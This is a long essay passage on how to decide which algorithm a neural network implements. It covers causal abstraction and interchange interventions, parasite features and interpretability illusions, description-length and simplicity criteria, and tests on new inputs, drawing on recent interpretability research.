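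The other main task was indirect object identification, in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, says that Kristi gave something away, and stops before naming the recipient. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second, and it outputs the other name. The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. The non-linear map still aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models after training, and it aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before, possibly because late training had made the information in them harder to reach.

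The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training, including before the model could do the task. Mappings with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model.

An untrained network has no procedure for working out who receives the mango, so the ability must have come from training φ. The IIA in these cases measures what the network and the mapping can do together. An IIA well above the network's own accuracy is a warning sign, but this helps only when the network does the task badly. If the network does the task well, a mapping that supplies its own algorithm can score the same as one that reveals the network's. The falling complexity of the mappings does seem to reflect something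 about the network, which is a reason to count complexity against a mapping. The learned mappings also failed on names that were not in their training, so success on new inputs might be another useful requirement.

### Keeping the mapping linear

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear mappings, which cannot implement the lookup table it relies on. They justify this restriction with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information along directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum of unit activations is enough to read it.

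There is a good mechanical reason to expect this, since each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum and can therefore easily use information encoded linearly. Geiger and colleagues list linear findings in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax. They also report that in a network trained on the equality task, no set of individual units matched the steps of the algorithm, but a rotation was enough to reveal them. The Pythia results also support the linear view, because linear maps became more successful as the model's own skill improved. Sutter and colleagues found this evidence suggestive but could not turn the intuition into an argument. The studies that Geiger and colleagues list are also weaker support than their number suggests, because the researchers assumed from the start that any variable they found would be linear.

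The linear representation hypothesis has counterexamples, at least in small networks. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Róbert Csordás and others on recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred and its length encodes the position, so no single direction isolates a position. Other cases are less clear. A model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers later found a linear representation. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that this need not count against the hypothesis, because features can add and scale linearly even if they have more than one dimension.

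Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) described growing evidence that models use representations too complex for the linear representation hypothesis. If they are right, researchers who allow only linear mappings will miss some real steps in a model's computation, and allowing more complex mappings to catch those steps risks finding steps that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is named after this problem, which is made worse because even linear mappings can find steps that aren't there.

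### Parasite features

Causal tests can mislead even when the mapping is linear. *Parasite Features* takes an ordinary English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and adds one neuron to a layer. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear mapping can make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

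The intervention swaps a coordinate that runs at 45 degrees between the inert gender neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Suppose the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence about a woman, both singular. Their states differ by 2 on the gender neuron but are equal on the number direction. Swapping the diagonal coordinate moves the base state along the diagonal, by 1 on each axis. If that is far enough to reach the plural region, "is" becomes "are", so the source sentence's gender has changed the verb even though the model never uses the gender neuron.

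More generally, a parasite feature joins two directions that are causally independent in the model. A discriminating direction separates the inputs into two groups, and a steering direction changes the output when we push the state along it. With any linear map, swapping one coordinate has the effect

h′ = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w,

where r is the direction along which the mapping reads the difference between the runs and w is the direction along which it moves the base state. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, which is why the example needed a diagonal. Other invertible linear maps can read along the discriminating direction and write mostly along the steering direction, with as much amplification as they need.

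The amplification can't be arbitrary. It has to carry the state across the output boundary when the two inputs belong to different groups, and must not do so when they belong to the same group. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc).

On the left, ε_gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference within a group along the discriminating direction. On the right, ε_max + δ_steer is the furthest a swap may have to move a state, and 2δ_disc is the minimum separation between the groups. Tight, well-separated groups therefore make parasites easy to build. Rotations can't amplify, so they need a wider separation, but a second theorem shows that they are also vulnerable.

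The experiments used mappings only slightly freer than rotations. Each mapping rotated the whole state and then applied a further linear map to two of its coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such a mapping made the subject's gender strongly affect the number of the verb. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swaps using the freer mappings multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for plain rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the freer mappings, multiplying the odds by about 13.

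Strictly, though, the gender algorithm isn't a causal abstraction of these models, because the condition from the previous section also covers runs with no intervention. In those runs, the algorithm predicts a plural verb after "the woman", while the models give a singular verb higher probability. A score that counts only the effects of swaps doesn't detect this mismatch.

The result for two-digit addition is harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 99% of these sums right, and a published benchmark suggested that it might carry the one as schoolchildren do. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model uses a carry variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations had failed to locate such a variable, but the slightly freer mapping succeeded.

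Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained mappings to make the presence or absence of a carry change the answer by other amounts, adding or subtracting n for each n from 1 to 9. No sensible procedure for addition has such a step, yet every mapping worked at least 96.6% of the time. This seems the most telling of their checks, because if the method finds nonsensical variables as easily as the plausible one, its success provides little evidence for the plausible one.

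They also placed the model's state at points across the mapping's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For both the gender feature and the carry feature, the inputs separated along one diagonal and the outputs along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own verb forms. They also deleted the two dimensions that the carry mapping used. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions. The drop is small, so the model hardly needs those dimensions, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. None of this shows that Llama has no carry variable, since it might represent one non-linearly.

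### The dispute over illusions

These results extend an older argument. *Parasite Features* describes the "interpretability illusions" that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues reported in 2024. In these cases, one direction separates the inputs but does not affect the output, and another affects the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. Swapping a coordinate that lies between the two activates the inactive direction. Makelov and colleagues considered such findings unfaithful because they rely on the part of the space that the rest of the network does not use.

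Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that swapping a genuine variable can also change activity that later layers ignore. This happens whenever a network represents the variable along a direction that is only partly visible to those layers. The reply seems right on this point, because an objection based only on ignored dimensions would also rule out genuine variables.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues instead attribute the fault to combining directions that are unrelated in the model's own processing. This account covers directions that are active on ordinary inputs, and it doesn't require the directions to be at right angles. But to apply it, we need to know which directions are unrelated. We can use English grammar to work out what a competent model should do with gender and verb number, but we have no guide that simple for the carry. The researchers don't fully define causal independence either,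 though they give conditions that they think are generally sufficient.

More interventions can sometimes settle the matter. In the model with the inert neuron, we can change the neuron alone and see that the verb stays the same. This supports the defender of causal match, who attributes false findings to missing experiments. However, the test works because we treat the neuron as a separate variable. Someone who thinks the diagonal coordinate is the real variable can regard changing the neuron alone as half an intervention. To answer this objection, we need a reason to prefer one set of variables over another.

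### Which translations count

Geiger and colleagues' account depends on which translations of the network are allowed. They require the algorithm to be a causal abstraction of some translation, which describes the network's states with new variables. The translation must come from a "suitable class", but they don't specify a single class for all cases.

They use two circuits for the equality task to show what depends on the choice. Circuit M is the algorithm from the previous section, where B₁ represents whether the first pair matches and B₂ represents whether the second does. In circuit M*, D₁ also represents whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

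M* can be translated into M, even though it looks like a different algorithm. We let B₁ be D₁ and define B₂ as true when D₁ and D₂ agree. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", then D₁ and D₂ disagree, so B₂ is false, and the second pair indeed doesn't match. Setting B₁ to true in M corresponds to fixing D₁ at true in M* and rewiring D₂ so that it indicates only whether the second pair matches. With these translated interventions, M* responds exactly as M does, even though D₁, like the gender neuron, is inert.

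Should we say that M* implements M? Geiger and colleagues allow that M* in a sense represents whether the first pair matches, because the translated operations have the right effects. But this representation is a set of ways to alter the circuit rather than a state of some part of it, which is far from what most people mean when they say that a system stores an intermediate result. A linear limit would exclude this translation, since a weighted sum of two true-or-false values can't represent whether they agree. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of limit should depend on what we want from computational explanations, and they recommend studying it in connection with generalisation and prediction.

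One can also read the theorem as a result about control. If a layer keeps all the information about the input and every output is reachable from it, then someone who can edit its states freely can make the network behave like any algorithm for the task. This could be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't help explain what the network does when nobody is editing it. In the addition experiments, for example, the mapping that shifts a sum by seven gives excellent control over Llama's answers, but no one thinks it explains how Llama adds.

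One could try to avoid the problem by fixing the mapping before running any swaps. The simplest choice is the identity map, which has no adjustable part that could encode the algorithm, although the experimenter still chooses the units. But it generally scored worst in the experiments of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, and it would miss the structure that a simple rotation reveals in the equality network. Any other fixed mapping must be justified by something other than how well it matches the algorithm. Strict limits don't guarantee a single best description either. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect descriptions even when the mapping could use nothing more flexible than cut-offs on groups of units.

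Causal tests therefore require us to limit the allowed mappings beforehand. Swaps can't provide this limit, because we need a mapping to define what swapping a step means. The remaining positions can be read as proposals for what the limit should be based on: the length of the description, its success on new inputs, the network's training, the variables in the world, or the purpose of whoever is asking.

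## The view that the simplest description decides

One way to limit the mapping between a system and an algorithm is to limit its length. The mapping can be short when the system actually runs the algorithm. Otherwise, the mapping has to contain the algorithm itself, so it takes more bits to write out.

Brian Tomasik gives an example from computer memory on his website, Reducing Suffering. Memory stores each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage, and a single rule, such as "high means 1", covers every location. We could instead choose a separate rule for each location and so interpret the memory as containing any file we liked. For a gigabyte of memory, it would take about eight billion bits to state these separate rules, but only one bit to state the single rule. Tomasik writes that such a location-by-location mapping "sneaks the complexity of the algorithm into the interpretation".

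Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, turns the idea into a criterion. An interpretation is a pair of functions, one that maps states of the physical system to states of an abstract machine and one that maps inputs of the machine to interventions on the system. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system, so the causal requirement still applies. Millhouse ranks the interpretations by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. The approach draws on earlier work on "real patterns", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

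Millhouse's later *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) explains that implementation comes in degrees on this account, and that the ranking discounts a mapping's length by the machine's complexity. A thousand-bit mapping is suspicious if the machine has two states, but not if it is a word processor. Millhouse also answers David Joslin's objection that virtual memory, which ordinary computers use, moves a program's data around while the program runs, so the mapping from hardware to program might seem hopelessly complicated. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. That seems right, since the computer keeps a table of where everything is, and a mapping can use the table instead of listing every move.

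### The waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) addresses the same problem by examining the computation that the mapping itself performs. If we label a waterfall's states as freely as Putnam labelled the rock's, the waterfall matches a chess program.

To win a chess game using a waterfall, a player would need one procedure to turn the position on the board into an initial state of the water, and another to turn the final state into a move. Aaronson expects these procedures to do all the chess computation. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall.

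Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve efficiently. By the natural definition, a problem is among the hardest if it helps to solve all the others once we translate them into it. But if the translator has as much time as an efficient solver, every problem qualifies, because the translator can ignore the supposedly hard problem and solve the original one itself. Theorists therefore use a weaker translator, for example one with very little working memory. Aaronson proposes the same rule for interpretations. Under this rule, the claim that a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent has content only if a method too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall can translate between them.

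This rule can give a different result from a count of bits. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation is short, but Aaronson estimates that it would need around 10⁶⁰ steps. A mapping that contained this program would be fairly simple by Millhouse's measure, before any discount, but would clearly fail Aaronson's test.

### Adding up the bits

To compare whole descriptions of a neural network, we can add three lengths:

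total cost = L(algorithm) + L(mapping) + L(errors).

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the algorithm. The second is the number needed to specify the mapping, meaning which units or directions stand for which steps and where the cut-offs lie. The third is the number needed to correct the description wherever it predicts the network wrongly, on ordinary runs or after interventions. Without the first term, the complete list of weights would score best, because it needs no mapping and makes no errors. Without the second, the criterion would allow the lookup-table mappings of Sutter, Minder and colleagues, and without the third, it would favour an algorithm that does nothing.

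All three lengths depend on a code fixed in advance, in which no description is the beginning of another, so that a reader can tell where each one ends. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that in any such code, at most 2ᵏ candidates can have a length of k bits or less. The principle of minimum description length is to choose the candidate with the shortest total length.

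The second term may not penalize a lookup-table mapping as heavily as the memory example suggests. The full table is enormous, but for a finite set of inputs, a short program could generate it. The program would run the algorithm on each swap, then search for unused activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The first term already counts the algorithm's length, so the mapping only has to refer to the algorithm, and the rest might fit on a page of code, or about 25,000 bits. A genuine mapping can easily be longer, since writing out a single direction in a layer of 4,096 units takes 65,536 bits at 16 bits per unit. A pure count of program length could therefore rank the fake mapping above the genuine one.

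We could block this by counting the mapping's running time as well, in the spirit of Aaronson's rule. Or we could require a format that can't express a general search, such as a plain list of numbers, and count a fixed number of bits for each. The mappings that Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried on the equality task then fall in a sensible order. The identity map needs almost no bits, a rotation of a 16-unit layer has 120 free numbers, and a non-linear map has as many as there are in the small network that computes it. So we can detect a gerrymandered mapping by counting bits, but only after we restrict the language for writing mappings.

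The third term grows with the amount of data. Suppose a 100-bit description predicts a network's yes-or-no answers with a 1% error rate, while the network's full list of weights takes a million bits and makes no errors. Correcting the short description's errors takes about 0.08 bits per run. After a thousand runs, the short description plus its corrections is still far smaller than the list of weights, but after about 12.4 million runs it is larger. So if a short description makes errors at a steady rate, enough testing will favor the finest description, the same preference that caused trouble for the causal view. Tomasik notices this preference in a version of his own proposal, where the best-scoring computation for a physical system might be the laws of physics.

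*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting a limit on the errors, rather than adding them to the description's length, and looking for the shortest description within that limit. This is possible because researchers have the network's exact weights and don't need to allow for noise in the data. The method works, but someone has to choose the limit, and a different limit can select a different description.

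### Two ways to write XOR

The choice of language can decide which description is simplest, even when the candidates make no errors and their mappings are equally complex. We can write XOR as "(a or b) and not (a and b)", or as "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". In a language with the gates AND, OR and NOT, the first formula uses four gates (one OR, two ANDs and one NOT) and the second uses five (two NOTs, two ANDs and one OR).

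Now suppose the language has only OR and AND-NOT, a gate that is true when its first input is true and its second is false. The second formula becomes short, with one AND-NOT for each bracket and an OR to join them. The first formula needs two AND-NOTs to express "a and b", as "a and not (a and not b)", plus an OR and a final AND-NOT.

| Gates in the language | (a or b) and not (a and b) | (a and not b) or (b and not a) |
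|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT | 4 gates | 5 gates |
| OR, AND-NOT | 4 gates | 3 gates |

The formulas are different algorithms because their intermediate steps differ. The hand-made XOR network can match only the first, because its hidden units have the same values whether a or b is the true input, while the second formula's intermediate steps distinguish these cases. A network whose hidden units compute a − b and b − a, with negative results replaced by zero, can match only the second. The causal test therefore rules out one algorithm in each network, and we don't need to count gates. But if both algorithms passed the causal test on some larger network and we chose the simpler one, our choice would depend on which gates we had put in the language.

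### The constant in the invariance theorem

The standard answer to worries about language is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language U, and K_V(x) the same for language V. If both languages are universal, meaning that each can express any computation, then there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

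*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) sketches the short proof. We write a translator, which is a program in U that runs programs written in V. Putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. The translator's length doesn't depend on x, so it adds a fixed number of bits. The same reasoning works with U and V swapped.

A change of language can move each candidate's length by up to c, so the order of two candidates is guaranteed to hold only if their lengths differ by more than 2c. A translator between two general-purpose languages might take thousands of bits. If one mapping needs eight billion bits more than another, no reasonable change of language will reverse the order, but a small difference can be reversed. In the XOR example, if we count only the bits that name the gates, the first formula is about 1.6 bits shorter in one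 language and 1 bit longer in the other.

The theorem also puts no upper limit on c. Anyone who wants a particular algorithm to have the shortest description can use a language with a one-symbol instruction for it. This looks like cheating, and several researchers have tried to say why. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, started from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. He let universal computers imitate one another at random and hoped to weight each computer by the long-run share of time spent on it. He proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all computers. Another idea is to accept only languages with a short translator into some reference language, but, as Leike remarks in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), someone still has to choose the reference language.

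Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is slightly more hopeful, because choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and it may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than to argue that a machine is. A neural network's own operations might support such an argument.

### What should be short?

Interpretability researchers cannot use Kolmogorov complexity directly, because no program can compute it for every object. They use substitutes, which give conflicting results. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of simplicity: parsimony (the number of things an explanation mentions), conciseness (its length in bits), and Kolmogorov complexity.

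Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers usually measure simplicity by how many features are active at once, a form of parsimony. But each feature takes more bits to name in a larger dictionary. Three active features from a dictionary of a million take about 60 bits, while five from a dictionary of a thousand take about 50, so the first description is more parsimonious but the second is more concise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length stopped features from splitting into needlessly fine ones, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the explanation unique. The explanation is unique only relative to the chosen code, however, and they regard the right measure of simplicity for interpretability as an open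 question.

Simplicity is one item on their longer list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they take to be signs of truth. Among the others are precision, success on new data and being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

so that no small edit to E improves the score. This is roughly the total cost with its sign reversed. Since the maximum is only local, two very different explanations can both be hard to vary, just as a landscape can have two peaks. They also recommend compact proofs, which reward an explanation for shortening a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy.

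Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation differently, into the bits for the wiring diagram, the bits for its components and the bits for relating those components to human concepts. They call the first two counts objective, although these also depend on a code, and the third subjective, because it varies with what the interpreter already knows. Breaking a component into simpler ones reduces the bits for components but increases the bits for wiring. Under their "parsimony criterion", a more compact version of the network gives a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and components as it adds to human interpretation. For example, replacing linear components with fewer non-linear ones might save bits and still make the network harder to understand.

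Researchers can guarantee that compression helps people interpret a network only if the code gives shorter descriptions to components that people find easier to interpret. This builds human convenience into the measure of length. That may be sensible for researchers who want to understand a network, but they can no longer claim that length is a property of the network alone.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the principle to a whole, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. It aims to need as few pieces as possible for each input, so that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, barely changes the output. The method automatically searches for the removals that change the output most.

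This demand is strict because a description can be short for each input and still be worthless. Suppose we create a separate piece for every training input and adjust it until it reproduces the model's output on that input. Each description then mentions only one piece, but together the pieces form a lookup table, which we could build without looking inside the model. Requiring that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination rules out the table. Counting the bits in all the pieces would also reveal the problem, because the table grows with the training data.

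The decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues found only partly meets their standard. After 20 steps of the adversary's search, the model's output differed from the original by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. They don't want perfect robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference from parts of the network that hardly matter, and so rule out good short descriptions. They suggest basing the required robustness on which removals people will want to make in practice, so practical interests again help to choose between short descriptions.

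Bushnaq and colleagues also ask what the short description should describe. Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of a network's activations, while their own method shortens the description of the parameters in use. Researchers want a short description of the computation, including the non-linear steps that turn one set of activations into the next. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy" for this, and say that nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

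### Near-ties

Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity (leaving out as much of the network as possible) could single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of an entirely different one.

Ties are hard to avoid because the formulas can have only a few sizes. The 56 XOR formulas in the search have a depth of at most three, so each has at most seven AND and OR gates. XOR needs at least three of these gates, so there are only five possible sizes, and at least twelve formulas must have the same size. Symmetry also produces ties, as with the two pathways that copy the same input. A full count of bits, including the cut-offs, might have separated some of the tied explanations, but probably by margins too small to survive a change of description language.

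One reply is to weight every interpretation instead of choosing one. Tomasik proposes a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the interpretation's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight. He wants to know which physical systems have feelings and how much those feelings matter, so he would multiply the moral value of each computation a system could be running by the computation's weight, then add up the results. An interpretation that needs a very large mapping gets almost no weight, and two of nearly equal complexity get similar weights.

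Weighting reduces the dependence on language but does not remove it. If we count only the bits that name gates, the first XOR formula gets three quarters of the combined weight in the language with AND, OR and NOT, but one third in the language with OR and AND-NOT. Tomasik also admits that the scheme strongly favours trivial computations. For example, any physical process implements a machine with two states, "before noon" and "after noon", and the mapping is extremely short. He considers accepting that such computations dominate the moral total. Someone studying a neural network can avoid this problem by considering only algorithms that do the network's task.

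Adding up weights solves the problem of ties over location, because the tied descriptions all support the same algorithm. The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* uses the example of a program that draws a scene. The programmer has to choose one of a cube's eight corners as the origin, and stating the choice takes three bits. But there are eight equally short programs, one for each corner, and adding their weights cancels the three bits. In the same way, if an algorithm fits a network in eight equally simple places, the eight descriptions together count as much as one description that is three bits shorter.

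Another reply is to accept near-ties and let simplicity decide only when the difference in description length is larger than the length of a translator between any of the languages seriously proposed. This excludes waterfalls and lookup tables but leaves the two XOR formulas tied. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, would go further and treat simplicity as one consideration among several, as when we balance simplicity against accuracy in fitting a curve to data. On the metaphysical reading, accepting near-ties means that sometimes there is no fact about which of two algorithms a network runs. This is consistent, but it doesn't provide a tie-breaker.

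The most promising reply is to base the description language on the network's own operations. Bushnaq and colleagues give the practical reason that an explanation using functions of a different form from the network's is hard to relate to the parameters that do the computing, which makes it hard to edit the network predictably. Geiger and colleagues similarly expect algorithms to predict behaviour on new inputs better when their variables are "native to how the system works". *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) takes this idea to its limit. Its method for shrinking networks keeps some of the activations and maps each to itself, so there is no learned mapping that could hide an algorithm.

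In the XOR example, using the network's own language removes the arbitrary preference for either formula but leaves them exactly tied. If we take the single unit as the network's basic operation, OR, AND and AND-NOT each require one unit. The first formula uses three units, for OR, AND and the final AND-NOT. The second also uses three, for two AND-NOTs and an OR.

It is also unclear which operations count as the network's own. The chip performs arithmetic on binary numbers, while engineers describe the network in terms of layers and attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. But Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces of computation spread over several heads, and Gauderis and colleagues note that the same computation can often be arranged in more or fewer layers. Weighted sums and simple non-linear rules are probably the least controversial choice, and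 they are a much better starting point than an arbitrary programming language.

### Whether short descriptions are more likely to be true

Even if we agreed on a description language, we would need a reason to think that the network implements the shorter of two descriptions. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that there is no consensus on whether the case for preferring simplicity is metaphysical, epistemic or pragmatic.

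A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which Aaronson presents as a partial justification of Occam's razor, supplies one argument. Suppose we fix a list of N candidate descriptions, one of which is right, and test them on randomly chosen cases. After

m = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every candidate which has passed them all will be wrong on at most a share ε of future cases from the same source. There are at most 2²⁰ descriptions of 20 bits or less, so with ε and δ both at 1%, about 1,850 swaps are enough. For descriptions of up to 20,000 bits, we would need about 1.4 million. This may help to explain why the non-linear mapping of Sutter, Minder and colleagues could fit one algorithm to a small set of swaps but not to a large one.

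The theorem is a good reason to distrust long mappings that have passed few tests. But its guarantee depends only on the number of candidates on the list. It is the same for a million convoluted descriptions, fixed before the tests, as for the million shortest. And if two descriptions on the list both pass, the guarantee covers both, so it gives no reason to prefer the shorter. Bennett (2024) makes a related objection in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, that simplicity is a property of a description's form while success on new cases is a property of its function, so any link between them depends on interpretation.

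Geiger and colleagues suggest a better link between simplicity and what a network computes. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn in a way that fits the principle of minimum description length. If training tends to find compact solutions, a trained network is more likely to use a compact algorithm. Simplicity would then be evidence of what the network learned, but it would not make a description correct. We would need to measure simplicity in a language in which the solutions favoured by training are short, and we would have to study training to find that language.

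## The view that holding up on new inputs decides

When descriptions tie, we can also test them on inputs that nobody used to find them. The hand-made XOR network accepts any numbers, not just 0 and 1. Suppose one description rounds each input to 0 or 1 and then computes OR and AND, while another adds the inputs and checks whether the total is nearer to 1 than to 0 or 2. They agree on the four ordinary inputs. But if A and B are both 0.4, the rounding description gives false, because both inputs round to 0, and the adding description gives true, because the total is 0.8. The network's hidden units take the values 0.8 and 0, so its output is 0.8, which counts as true. The adding description matches the network here and for every other pair of inputs between 0 and 1.

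Descriptions that fit the tested inputs equally well usually make different predictions on other inputs, as these do. If a description fits only because of accidents in the test, there is no reason to expect it to work on new inputs, so one that keeps predicting correctly has probably captured what the network does. This criterion doesn't require choosing a description language, and it counts against gerrymandered mappings. For instance, the non-linear mappings that aligned an algorithm with untrained language models failed on names that were missing from the mappings' training data.

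"Holding up" can mean several things, and a description can hold up in one sense but not another. It can mean that the description gives the same outputs as the network on new inputs. It can also mean that the description matches the network's internal states on those inputs, so that interchange interventions still work. Or it can mean stability, where the method of finding the description gives the same result when we add noise or slightly change the test.

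### From faces to arrows

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a child doing the equality task to argue for testing on new inputs. The child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and we might suppose that the child checks each pair separately and then compares the two answers. The child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If our hypothesis is right, the child should manage the task with arrows in place of faces, because the only change is that the comparison now receives directions instead of facial expressions. If the child fails, the original test didn't probe the ability we had in mind, and the internal state we took to represent "same" represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

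Geiger and colleagues argue that holding up on new inputs matters in practice because we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, the tasks that interest us are open-ended, and we often want to know what further training will do. They find it hard to imagine what more we could demand than a causal abstraction if we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one system at one time.

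This argument is about explanation. Geiger and colleagues keep their causal account of implementation and use new inputs to decide which true claims of implementation are worth making. They think that depends partly on the goals of whoever wants the explanation. A metaphysical reading needs the stronger claim that a system that fails on new inputs was never running the algorithm on the old ones. The example of the child doesn't show this, because a child who is baffled by arrows might still compare faces exactly as we supposed.

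### Predicting when a language model is wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a causal description found on ordinary prompts helps predict the model's behavior on unusual ones. The five tasks, run mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were indirect object identification, checking whether an item's price lies between two bounds, factual knowledge, multiple-choice exams and following instructions. For each task, they made two kinds of unusual prompt, for example by adding typos or replacing the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign.

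Huang and colleagues' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, first uses a linear mapping to locate a variable of a known algorithm in the model. It then copies that variable's state from the run on a new prompt into runs on other prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct. They scored each method by how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

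On ordinary price questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, and a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's state at the end of the prompt scored 0.955. When the researchers changed the currency format, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. In the indirect-object task with names from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, while the best method based on the model's confidence scored 0.767. Counterfactual simulation beat the other methods in eight of the ten unusual settings.

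Huang and colleagues also suggest that if two places in the network match a variable with similar IIA, we might prefer the one that better predicts whether the model will be correct. IIA and predictive success generally rose together, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some states in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. New inputs can therefore separate candidates that score alike on a causal test.

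However, the candidates here were locations. Each task had one algorithm, taken from earlier research, and the study never compared two incompatible algorithms. The algorithm also did not have to keep matching the model on the new prompts. The method works because the model tends to be wrong where the algorithm stops matching it, and a rival algorithm that stopped matching on the same prompts would predict errors equally well. The result does show that the variables have something to do with how the model gets its right answers, which we could not say of a parasite feature.

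### Simplified networks that come apart

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) report less encouraging evidence in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The second layer finds the most recent unclosed bracket. To simplify this layer, they kept only the main directions of variation in the vectors that determine where it attends. Four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all the network's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the network was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

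Another simplification made the layer look only at the single earlier bracket with the highest score. This version matched the network on new patterns as well, and diverged from it only when the nesting was deeper than in training. On those deeper patterns, the network got about 75% of the closing brackets right and the simplified version got slightly more. Its higher accuracy made it a better account of how to match brackets but a worse description of the network, because it did not reproduce all of the network's errors.

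Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one part of a model changed its predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. In the worst case, which involved repeating a word from earlier in the code, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of the Java examples and as few as 61% of those in another language.

These failures support the demand for new inputs, because wrong descriptions would have passed a test on familiar inputs. They also make it hard to know when to stop testing. The version that looks at a single bracket held up on unfamiliar patterns, and someone who stopped testing there would have been confident in it.

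### Stability and guarantees

A circuit that changes whenever we change the examples is a poor candidate for what the network does. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change. They first calculated the exact effect of single connections in GPT-2 small and found that it varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of about half the average. With the fast approximation that researchers use in practice, the standard deviation was larger than the average.

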